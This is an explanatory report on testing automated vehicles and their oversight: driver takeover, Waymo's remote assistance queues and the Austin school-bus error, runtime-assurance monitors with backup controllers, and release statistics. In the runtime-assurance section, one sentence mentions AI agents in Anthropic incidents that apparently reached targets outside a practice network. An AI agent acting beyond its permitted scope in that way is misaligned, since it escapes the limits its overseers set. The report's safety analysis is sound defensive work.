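The NTSB's probable cause included the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been present. The NTSB also cited repeated console freezes that nobody had properly resolved. A test that measured only takeover time would have given an excellent result, because the pilot had control at once. The problem was that he misunderstood the situation, including which mode the lever was in.

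Blocking the transfer until the levers match is more dependable than using a checklist. With a checklist, a person has to remember a hidden difference during an emergency, when people are most likely to skip steps. The same fix applies to a car that would otherwise return control while the driver's foot is resting on the accelerator.

### Failures that give no takeover request

Takeover time is measured from the machine's request, so it is undefined when the machine does not detect its own failure, as when a car misreads a red awning as a stop sign. Perry and Ammari interviewed an owner whose car would try to stop in the middle of the road at the top of a hill because, he said, it could not see the road beyond. The driver has to notice the error, work out what the car is doing and press the accelerator before someone drives into the back of it.

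Testers should time the handover from when the fault begins, not from when the car signals it. Suppose a car with a faulty camera drifts sideways at 0.3 metres per second and has 0.9 metres between its wheels and the edge of the lane. It will leave the lane in three seconds. The average takeover time after a clear alarm is 2.72 seconds, so a driver who has to notice the drift first will often take over too late.

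Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to respond when the automation fails. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) still crashed. Some had apparently expected the car to act. Sensors that track eyes and hands would not have detected this expectation, and a takeover request would not have corrected it.

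Testers can introduce faults that require a person to take control, in a simulator or on a closed track, without telling participants which drive will contain one. They should record how many people notice in time, how many notice too late and how many never respond, because an average reaction time would leave out the last group.

### Better drivers or better designs?

Manufacturers can train and monitor the person, or they can build a machine that never needs help at short notice. Bainbridge's analysis supports training. She observed that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training because operators rarely have to intervene. Suppose a car requests a takeover once every 100 hours and its owner drives 300 hours a year. The owner will practise taking over three times a year, probably in easy conditions.

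Private drivers also receive far less training than pilots. The motoring federation FIA points out in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that a car's ability to drive itself does not ensure that an everyday driver will know how to operate it safely. The federation plans to help educate drivers, which can correct false beliefs about what a car does but is unlikely to keep someone attentive for hours.

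Monitoring can catch a driver who has fallen asleep or left the seat. An article in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International about Mercedes' Level 3 system notes that technology can track gaze, head posture and hands, but not whether someone's mind is on driving. Such a monitor would not have flagged Victor's 21 drivers.

A car that can always stop by itself avoids most of these difficulties, but stopping is also risky. In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cars, each car requests a takeover once a week. If three drivers in 1,000 fail to respond within the ten seconds, the fleet would make about 15,000 unplanned stops a year, some of them in a live motorway lane. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN negotiators have postponed deciding how to treat a collision to which the chosen stopping place contributed.

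The Nogales drone shows the danger of trusting an automatic fallback too easily. Its fallback depended on the engine, which had just stopped. A car would have the same flaw if its emergency stop for a camera failure depended on that camera.

Where a machine lets people look away, designing it to stop automatically should take priority over training and monitoring them. A manufacturer can test an automatic stop thousands of times and improve it with each version, but human attention will not improve in the same way. With the stop in place, nobody's life depends on a driver looking up in time, and training and monitoring reduce the number of unnecessary stops. A human may remain the main safeguard for aircraft that cannot simply stop and for prototypes whose software is not yet reliable. These operators need short shifts, regular practice and no competing task, and a second person may be worth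 the cost.

### When a handover passes

The criteria below apply to a system that lets its driver do other things. The 5% limit, the 4-second reserve and the 30-second period are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own figures.

| What to check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the transfer | The record shows one exact time for the takeover request | Testers can read different start times from the same record |
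| Driver never responds | The car reaches a safe stop in every run | The car releases control or causes a collision in any run |
| Driver is not ready | The car keeps control until gaze, posture and response are all suitable | The car releases control because a hand touches the wheel |
| Time in reserve | At most 5% of drivers have less than 4 seconds left after their first input | More than 5% do, or the test is too small to tell |
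| Quality of control | In the next 30 seconds, drivers have no more collisions, lane departures or hard braking than in the same scene driven manually | They have more, however quickly they responded |
| Control settings | The system blocks the transfer until the settings match | A wrongly set lever, pedal or mode takes effect |
| Fault with no request | The car avoids a collision even if the driver does nothing | Avoiding the collision depends on the driver noticing |

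A Level 2 car could not meet the last criterion, but its driver has agreed to watch the road. The criterion is strict because a Level 3 driver is allowed to stop watching.

Testers also need enough participants. In the worked example, 3.6% of drivers with a ten-second budget have less than 4 seconds left, so the car meets the 5% limit. Even with about 500 drivers, a test would have only about a 50% chance of showing this with 95% confidence. For a failure that should never occur, such as releasing control to a sleeping driver, 299 independent runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

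The test needs many participants rather than repeated trials with the same few. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster once they have experienced a takeover, so only each person's first unexpected request represents a driver who has gone months without one. The sample should include older drivers, tired drivers and people absorbed in a film. If the slowest group fails, the overall result should be a fail, even if the average across all participants is good.

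## Testing remote assistance for a whole fleet

A driverless taxi has no driver on board to take over, so when its software cannot settle a question, the car sends the question to a person in an office. This person provides remote assistance, which means giving information or advice while the car still does the driving, unlike remote driving, where the person steers. Hundreds of cars share a few of these assistants, so testing one car with one assistant is not enough.

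### How a car asks for help

In Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the taxi company compares the arrangement to phoning a friend. It gave a fuller account in a letter of 17 February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with replies from Waymo's competitors. A request goes through four steps:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a question. It may do this as a precaution even when it could carry on alone.
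2. Software passes the question to a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of request.
3. The agent answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The car uses the advice or rejects it, and the agent takes the next question, probably from a different car.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers. The average exchange takes seconds, and the car stays in control throughout.

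A few agents can serve many cars because they respond only when a car requests help, instead of monitoring the cars. Remote assistance would therefore not help a car that mistakes a red awning for a stop sign with high confidence, because the car would not send a request.

Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but at the time of the report had never used it outside training. Zoox, another robotaxi company, tracks how busy its agents are and can put fewer taxis into service when the agents have too much to do.

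All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. That is probably right, since a car may request help as a precaution. But nobody outside a company can work out whether it has enough agents without knowing the request rate in the busiest hour of the year.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

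A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers learn to do. Sometimes a car also asks an agent to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages.

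Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the area without power at some point. From noon onwards, they encountered dark traffic signals without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or returning them to the depot.

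The cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a figure the commission defines as stops that a car cannot end without outside help. Over 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases. Waymo attached several caveats to the count:

- Not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some cars may have been stuck in the general congestion, held up by erratic drivers or waiting at a busy merge.
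- Unless an expert reviews each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received.
- Some of the cars that people retrieved had already parked out of the way of traffic.

These caveats are fair, and the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been more than four crossings for each long stop. But the 96% is less reassuring because a car that blocked a junction for 50 minutes and then drove away counts as one that continued by itself. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

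SFCTA, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, summarised that hearing. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. (SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 taxis stalled, but this is the number of stops. The 829 cars averaged about two each.)

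The city's emergency dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo to get the cars moved. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the same event overloaded both the cars' line to Waymo and the city's.

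Waymo apologised and accepted that first responders were removing too many of its cars. City officials said that removing them was not the city's job at all. A month earlier, however, Waymo had told the commission in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address.

### How the queue forms

This can happen even when nothing has broken. In an invented example, a city has 800 cars and 10 agents, and each answer takes 30 seconds. One agent can answer 120 questions an hour, so all ten can answer 1,200.

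On a normal day, each car sends one question an hour. The agents receive 800 questions and are busy two-thirds of the time. If the questions arrive at random, the average wait for a free agent is less than two seconds.

Then the power fails, and each moving car asks three questions an hour. The fleet starts by sending 2,400 questions an hour, twice as many as the agents can answer, and a queue forms. It does not grow forever, because a waiting car asks nothing new. The queue levels off when the cars still moving ask exactly as many questions as the agents can answer. With *N* cars, *C* answers per hour and *r* questions per moving car per hour, the number of cars waiting is:

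*N* − *C*/*r* = 800 − 1,200/3 = 400

Half the fleet is stopped, waiting for an agent. The agents release 20 cars a minute, so a car that joins the queue now waits about 20 minutes.

| Questions per moving car per hour | Cars waiting or receiving an answer | Time until the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 7 | About half a minute |
| 2 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 600 | 30 minutes |

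The trouble begins at 1.5 questions per car per hour, which is only 50% above normal. At three questions per car per hour, about 250 cars are already waiting after 20 minutes, and 380 after an hour. Even if demand then returned to normal at once, the agents would need about 40 minutes to clear the queue.

Throughout this, every car meets its requirement to stop and wait when it is unsure, and every agent meets theirs to answer within 30 seconds of opening a question. A test of one car with one agent would pass every time. The specification lacks a requirement for the fleet, such as "In a citywide power cut, no more than 1% of the cars stand in a traffic lane for over two minutes while waiting for an answer."

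A real queue can be worse than this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, warned that companies that manage their requests badly can suffer spiralling delays, beyond those caused by a shortage of agents. This could happen, for example, if answers arrive too late. If the scene has changed in a quarter of cases and the car has to send another request, the ten agents release only 900 cars an hour. The queue then levels off at 500 cars, and each one waits about 33 minutes.

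Smith also noticed that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others. If an agent answers the second car in a blocked lane before the first, the second car still cannot move, so the order of the answers matters as well as their number. A system that handles each car as a separate case cannot take this order into account.

### Testing for demand that arrives all at once

The invented city could eliminate its queue by having more than 20 agents on duty, keeping fewer than 400 cars on the road or halving the number of questions. Waymo has worked mainly on reducing the questions. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there no longer need to ask about dark signals, as Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports from the hearing. An internal alert also warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase.

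Both changes are sensible, and the alert would help most in the first few minutes. But marking a blackout prevents only the requests that the blackout would cause. A flood or a map error could still make hundreds of cars request help with something else. Marking blackouts also means relying more on the car's own judgement at junctions where Waymo used to want a second opinion, so testers need to check those crossings again.

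Testing for a surge requires loading the whole system. Testers can feed recorded requests to working agents at two, three and six times the normal rate, then measure how many cars are stopped in traffic, how long the longest wait lasts and how long the system takes to recover. It is worth increasing the load until the system fails, because a pass at three times the normal rate does not show whether the limit is 3.1 or 30 times normal. The test should include the hotline and the crews who fetch stranded cars, because the event that causes the surge will also bring them more work.

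The test should also measure the accuracy of the agents' answers. To answer 2,400 questions an hour, the ten agents would have to cut their time on each from 30 seconds to 15. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, and in a surge an agent may have to sacrifice one for the other.

Audits of training and procedures are unlikely to find such problems. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's assistance centres and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's best practice. Waymo's description of the audit covers training, daily operations and cybersecurity, but mentions no test under extreme load.

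#### When the connection fails

The cars in San Francisco could evidently still send their questions. A longer power cut might disable the mobile network too, and then adding agents would not help. Waymo and Zoox say that a car without a connection can find a place to pull over by itself. Testers should check this with the whole fleet, since a street with room for one stopped taxi may not have room for 30.

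In Smith's view, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits for help has Level 4 automation. A car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably only at Level 3. Waymo describes its system as Level 4.

Partial failures need separate tests, because a late answer can be more dangerous than none. Suppose an agent sees an empty crossing and replies "Clear to go", but the reply takes eight seconds to arrive and by then a pedestrian has stepped out. Waymo says its cars keep checking advice against their surroundings while they drive. Testers can check this in simulation by delaying the answer and changing the scene before it arrives. They should also cut the connection at each stage of a request, including after the agent sends the reply but before the car receives it.

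### Austin, 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the hinged signs on the side of a bus that tell other drivers to stop. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, events then unfolded as follows:

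1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed.

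Nobody collided with anyone. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained what the agent saw.

The cars in San Francisco waited too long for a human to answer, while the car in Austin had already done the right thing before a human's answer reversed it.

#### An ambiguous question

The car's question combined two questions. An agent could answer "No" because the vehicle is not a school bus, or because it is a school bus whose signals are off. A hurried agent might also answer "No" because the lights are hard to see. In its account, the NTSB does not say whether the agent could choose "I can't tell".

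It would be clearer to ask "Is the stop arm extended?" and offer the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell". Testers can compare wordings by showing the same recorded scenes to different groups of agents and counting the mistakes. The scenes should include low sun, rain on the lens, a lorry hiding half the bus and traffic that drives past illegally. Four vehicles had passed the bus before the agent in Michigan replied, and an agent who sees traffic flowing may well conclude that passing is legal.

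#### How many wrong answers a fleet receives

Rare mistakes add up in a large fleet. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week. If one ride in 100 raised a question where a wrong answer could be dangerous, and agents answered 99.9% of these questions correctly, the cars would receive about four of these wrong answers a week. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, agents would have to answer about 3,000 test questions in a row without a mistake.

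Testers therefore have to assume that some answers will be wrong and check how the car responds to them. In simulation, they can replace correct answers with false ones and count how often the car obeys. All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his report concludes that the Austin case casts doubt on this.

The companies' assurance may cover only some kinds of advice. Waymo wrote that its cars reject unsafe path suggestions, and a car can check a path against its own sensors, for example by detecting a cyclist who is about to cross it. A statement that a bus's signals are off is harder to check, because the car requested help when it was unsure about those signals. A test that used only bad paths would miss false statements like this one.

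#### When the car should keep waiting

A further calculation with invented figures shows how much a "no" should count for. Suppose the car's own sensors make it 95% likely that the bus's signals are on, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. Before the answer arrives, the odds that the signals are on are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. A "no" is 49 times as likely when the signals are off (98%) as when they are on (2%). The new odds are:

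19 × 1/49 ≈ 0.39 to 1

The probability that the signals are on is therefore still about 28%. Although the agent is very reliable, the car should stay where it is, because driving on could kill a child and waiting would delay the car by perhaps a minute.

A second "no" from another agent would reduce the probability to about 0.8%, but only if the two agents' mistakes were independent. If both looked at the same poor picture, the second answer would reduce it much less.

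A reasonable rule is to let remote advice make a car more cautious immediately, but to require further evidence before it makes the car less cautious. However, this rule would have lengthened the queues in San Francisco. In the invented city, a second opinion on every question would raise the load from 800 answers an hour to 1,600, which is more than the ten agents can give even on a normal day. Working at full capacity, they could give second opinions on at most half of the questions. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which answers could hurt someone if wrong, and reserve second opinions for those.

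### Is the agent a driver?

The two cases have revived an argument about what these agents do. Waymo insists that they only advise. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that some of them in effect fill a driving role. Waymo had described an agent's information as just one additional input to the car, but Koopman points out that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) sees nothing shameful in the arrangement and wants people to talk more openly about the partnership between humans and automated vehicles.

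For a tester, what the law calls remote assistance matters less than its effect on the car. If a remote agent's answer can release a car stopped beside a school bus, that answer controls the car at that moment, so the agents, their screens and the wording of the questions need as much testing as the brakes.

The political debate has focused on where the agents are. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold a local driving licence, not an American one. Senator Edward J. Markey asked the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). There is no federal standard for remote assistance. Markey's office announced a bill with rules on agents' location and qualifications, transmission delays and reporting.

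Only the reporting rules address what went wrong in San Francisco. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay as about 0.15 seconds to its American centres and 0.25 seconds to those abroad, whereas the cars in the invented queue wait 20 minutes. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, not abroad. The stop arms were still extended when the car drove past, so a delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to explain the mistake. Qualifications could matter, since knowing American school-bus law would help an agent answer this question, but the NTSB has published nothing about this agent's training.

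### A fix for one cause of a violation

The Austin incident came after Waymo had recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses. NHTSA began investigating on 17 October 2025, prompted by an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car stopped at a school bus and then drove round the front of it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

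Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a function that keeps its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on to clear the road.

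This is a feature interaction like those between a drone's boundary and collision functions. Keeping out of a bus's way is usually right, and better predictions are an improvement, but together they produced a violation that no one had specified. The update arrived after Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July, so those miles could not have revealed the violation. Koopman argues more generally that if the behaviour was new, different software had in effect driven the earlier miles.

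Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district had meanwhile recorded 19 violations. According to The Robot Report, the district wrote that one car had passed a bus while a student was still in the road, and that five of the violations came after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet been updated, since Waymo installed the correction gradually. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when students board and leave buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that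 Waymo replied publicly that it would not suspend the service and believed its fixes were sufficient.

The incident of 12 January happened eight weeks after the last car had received the correction, and another followed on 14 January. In the first, the car drove on because a person gave it a wrong answer, not because it had calculated that it was in the way. A team that checked only the recalled function would have declared the problem solved, although the fleet could still commit the same violation for another reason. Testers need to start from the violation and look for every way it can happen, then repeat those tests with each new version of the software, with the remote agents included.

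### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (an inquiry into whether a recall has worked) covering 2,895 Waymo cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the correction complete. NHTSA will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not found that the correction failed.

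Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA's and Waymo's statements can both be true if most of the later incidents fell between mid-November and March.

In Austin, the absence of citations is decent evidence that the fix works, because the school district recorded more than one violation a week in the autumn of 2025 and many buses carry cameras that record passing cars. It is much weaker evidence in other cities. Phil Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car. A company that wants to know whether its fix works should search its own cars' recordings for every stopped school bus instead of counting citations.

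Koopman also asks who should decide when a fleet stands down. He counts two failed fixes and suggests that a company unwilling to stop during school hours could put safety drivers in its cars or use school bus tracking apps to avoid the buses. He would like states to consider penalty points for automated vehicles, as for human drivers, with suspension after repeated violations. A pause at school times affects a few hours a day, which seems a modest restriction while a known violation is still happening and its cause is uncertain.

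The argument against a pause is that it would put more passengers in cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. On 12 January, the Waymo car was one of six vehicles that did so, and School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites an estimate of 39.3 million such violations a year in the United States. Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers at this from the start. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require the total number of violations and the number of school buses the cars encountered, but NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential.

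## Limiting behaviour in use and deciding on release

Even well-chosen tests leave most possible combinations untried when a system goes into service. Engineers can build in a limit that applies regardless of the main software's output, and release the system in stages as evidence accumulates.

### A monitor and a trusted backup

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a system in use and switches to a simpler, trusted controller before the system crosses a safety limit. Zheng and colleagues base their version on a design called the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

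- The complex controller does the work in normal conditions. It may contain neural networks that nobody can fully verify.
- The monitor repeatedly compares the state of the system with a written limit.
- The backup controller does something simple enough to verify, such as braking in a straight line.
- The switching rule determines when the backup takes over and when it gives control back.

Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switching rule, but the safety limit no longer depends on the complex controller. According to the Department of Defense, the same arrangement can protect any controller that fits its interface. It also lets testers try riskier manoeuvres, because the backup can recover the vehicle.

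Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes begin to act 0.2 seconds after the monitor's signal and slow the car by 6 metres per second squared. By the stopping-distance formula given earlier, the car needs:

20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 4 + 33.3 ≈ 37 metres

The monitor must therefore act before the gap shrinks to 37 metres, with a margin. If it checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 2 metres between checks. If the sensor can also overstate distances by 5%, the monitor must switch at a measured gap of about 41 metres.

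The braking figure matters more than either correction. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 54 metres to stop. A monitor that assumed a dry road and acted 37 metres from the obstacle would let the car hit it at about 42 km/h.

Setting the limit at 54 metres in all weathers would be safer for this car but would cause hard braking on dry roads when the complex controller was about to slow down smoothly, and a driver behind might not expect it. The rule for switching back also needs a margin, because if the complex controller regained control as soon as the gap exceeded 41 metres, the two controllers could alternate several times in a few seconds.

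### What the guarantee depends on

The calculation supports the claim that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the complex controller does, provided that the monitor detects the obstacle in time, the brakes work as assumed and stopping is safe.

Detection is usually the weakest of these conditions. A monitor that uses the same camera and neural network as the complex controller will miss the same pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues note that sensor noise and uncertain perception carry over into the description of the surroundings that later software uses. Their proposal that a detector should report "unknown" when it is unreliable also helps here, because the monitor can respond by slowing down. Giving the monitor a separate sensor, such as radar, helps too.

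Whether stopping is safe depends on the surroundings. During San Francisco's blackout, waiting at a dark junction was safe for one car but harmed the city when hundreds did it. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite positioning is unavailable and a collision could, at worst, cause a fire or explosion. The project combined laboratory experiments on a real drone with tests in a simulated mine. If the drone loses its signal, its fallback is to retrace its path and land safely. This suits a mine better than landing on the spot would, but it assumes that the path is still clear.

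If a human shares control, the system must also alert that person when it switches to the backup controller. A driver who thinks the car is braking for no reason may press the accelerator, and engineers must decide in advance whether the pedal overrides the backup. Without the alert and a fixed rule for the pedal, runtime assurance creates a new kind of mode confusion. Testers can check for it by freezing a simulation just after a switch and asking the driver which controller is active and what the pedal will do.

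The best-known example in flight is an automatic system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot does not pull up in time, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and climbs. In 2016, it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn. The system acts as late as it safely can, because pilots would not tolerate one that interrupted ordinary low flying. Its task is easier than that of a car's monitor, because mountains are mapped and stationary, while pedestrians can step into the road.

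According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, even defining the boundary is a significant challenge on a street, because it depends on many quantities, all of which the monitor has to check in real time. The monitor also uses computing power, makes the whole design more complex and needs verification itself.

Runtime assurance can stop unforeseen behaviour only if that behaviour would break a limit set in advance. The car that stops for red awnings keeps a safe distance from everything, so a distance monitor would never intervene. Similarly, a filter that blocked every address outside the practice network would have contained the AI agents in Anthropic's incidents, however they had classified their targets, but it would not stop an agent that stays inside the network and deletes the wrong file. Designers also need to choose the backup action carefully, because halting an agent halfway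 through moving a database may do more damage than letting it finish.

### How much a clean record proves

Before release, someone has to judge how often the whole arrangement will fail. Suppose each trial has a probability *p* of failure. The probability of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A clean record of *n* trials therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about:

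3/*n*

American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles. To show that an automated car has fewer than one fatal crash in that distance, its developer needs about 300 million miles without one. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take nearly 14 years to cover this distance. A single fatal crash adds years more:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to support a rate below 1 per 100 million |
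|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

Good cars will often fail this test, because even a car with half the permitted rate of fatal crashes has only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A developer who stops counting at the first 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or who discards an earlier period that contained one, has not met the standard.

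The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Three hundred million miles on dry suburban roads provide little evidence about driving in snow. When several cars with the same software encounter the same roadworks on the same night, their results are closer to one trial than to several.

### What a software update does to the evidence

Strictly, a safety record applies only to the software version that drove those miles. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives a new version every six weeks. Each version then covers 30 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, that distance supports only the claim that the rate is below 10 per 100 million miles, which is ten times the target. On this reading, no company that updates its software regularly will ever have enough evidence about deaths.

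Less serious crashes are frequent enough to measure. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, they would have 30 in the 30 million miles that one version covers. If the fleet had six in the same distance, its rate would be below 0.4 per million miles with 95% confidence. Six weeks would then be enough to show a reduction in injuries, though this would not guarantee fewer deaths.

Restarting the mileage count with every version is too strict, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. An update to one function can still change what another does, as in Waymo's school-bus recall, so adding together the miles from all versions is too generous.

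A reasonable compromise is to run the old and new versions through the same recorded drives and examine every situation in which the car would act differently. Miles driven with the old version remain decent evidence where the two versions act alike. Engineers have to compare the behaviour of the whole car, because comparing only the altered function would have missed the school-bus fault. They also need recordings of the relevant situations. Recordings made during the summer holidays, for example, would contain hardly any school buses.

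#### Releasing in stages

Some faults will still get through, so developers at first limit the number of machines that run a new version and the situations in which they use it. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends task-based certification, which resembles the way people earn qualifications during training. An authority approves a machine for limited operations involving particular tasks, then adds other tasks as evidence accumulates. Waymo similarly expands through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

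Suppose an update makes cars do something dangerous once every 100,000 miles. In a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week, this would happen about 50 times a week. If the company first installed the update on 1% of its cars, it would happen about once every two weeks. If staff needed a week to notice and understand the problem, there would be perhaps one incident in that time instead of 50.

Releasing an update in stages takes time. By the 3/*n* rule, that 1% would have to drive 300,000 miles without an incident to support a rate below one in 100,000 miles, which would take six weeks. A company that moves to the next stage after three days without an incident has limited the damage but learned very little about whether the update is safe.

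### A good average and a freeway ban

Waymo has the largest record of driverless miles to compare with these rules. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's own analysis of more than 270 million such miles, up to June that year, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites another company figure, 95% fewer serious crashes.

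Chance cannot explain a gap this large over so many miles. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes, the cars had about 180, give or take about 25 from random variation. The choice of comparison could matter more, because human drivers do not report every minor crash and robotaxis drive on particular streets at particular hours. Waymo also did the analysis itself. Even so, an error in the comparison would have to be very large to account for the entire 82% reduction. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Even with no fatal crashes, 270 million miles would be enough to show only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human rate, and those miles were driven by many versions of the software.

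During the same year, the cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones six times |
| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs a software fix and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
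| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

The first three rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in which Waymo gave two possible causes. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause would be another conflict between functions, since avoiding hazards and staying out of closed lanes are both correct but the software would have prioritised them wrongly. The June fix improved the software's recognition of construction zones, gave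 them more weight and made the vehicles slow down near them. The next failure came three days after the November update, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on the recall filing.

A day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on another freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles then found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where workers and equipment are present. The department's order covers both testing and passenger service until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo went beyond the order and stopped freeway driving in all its markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this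 was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

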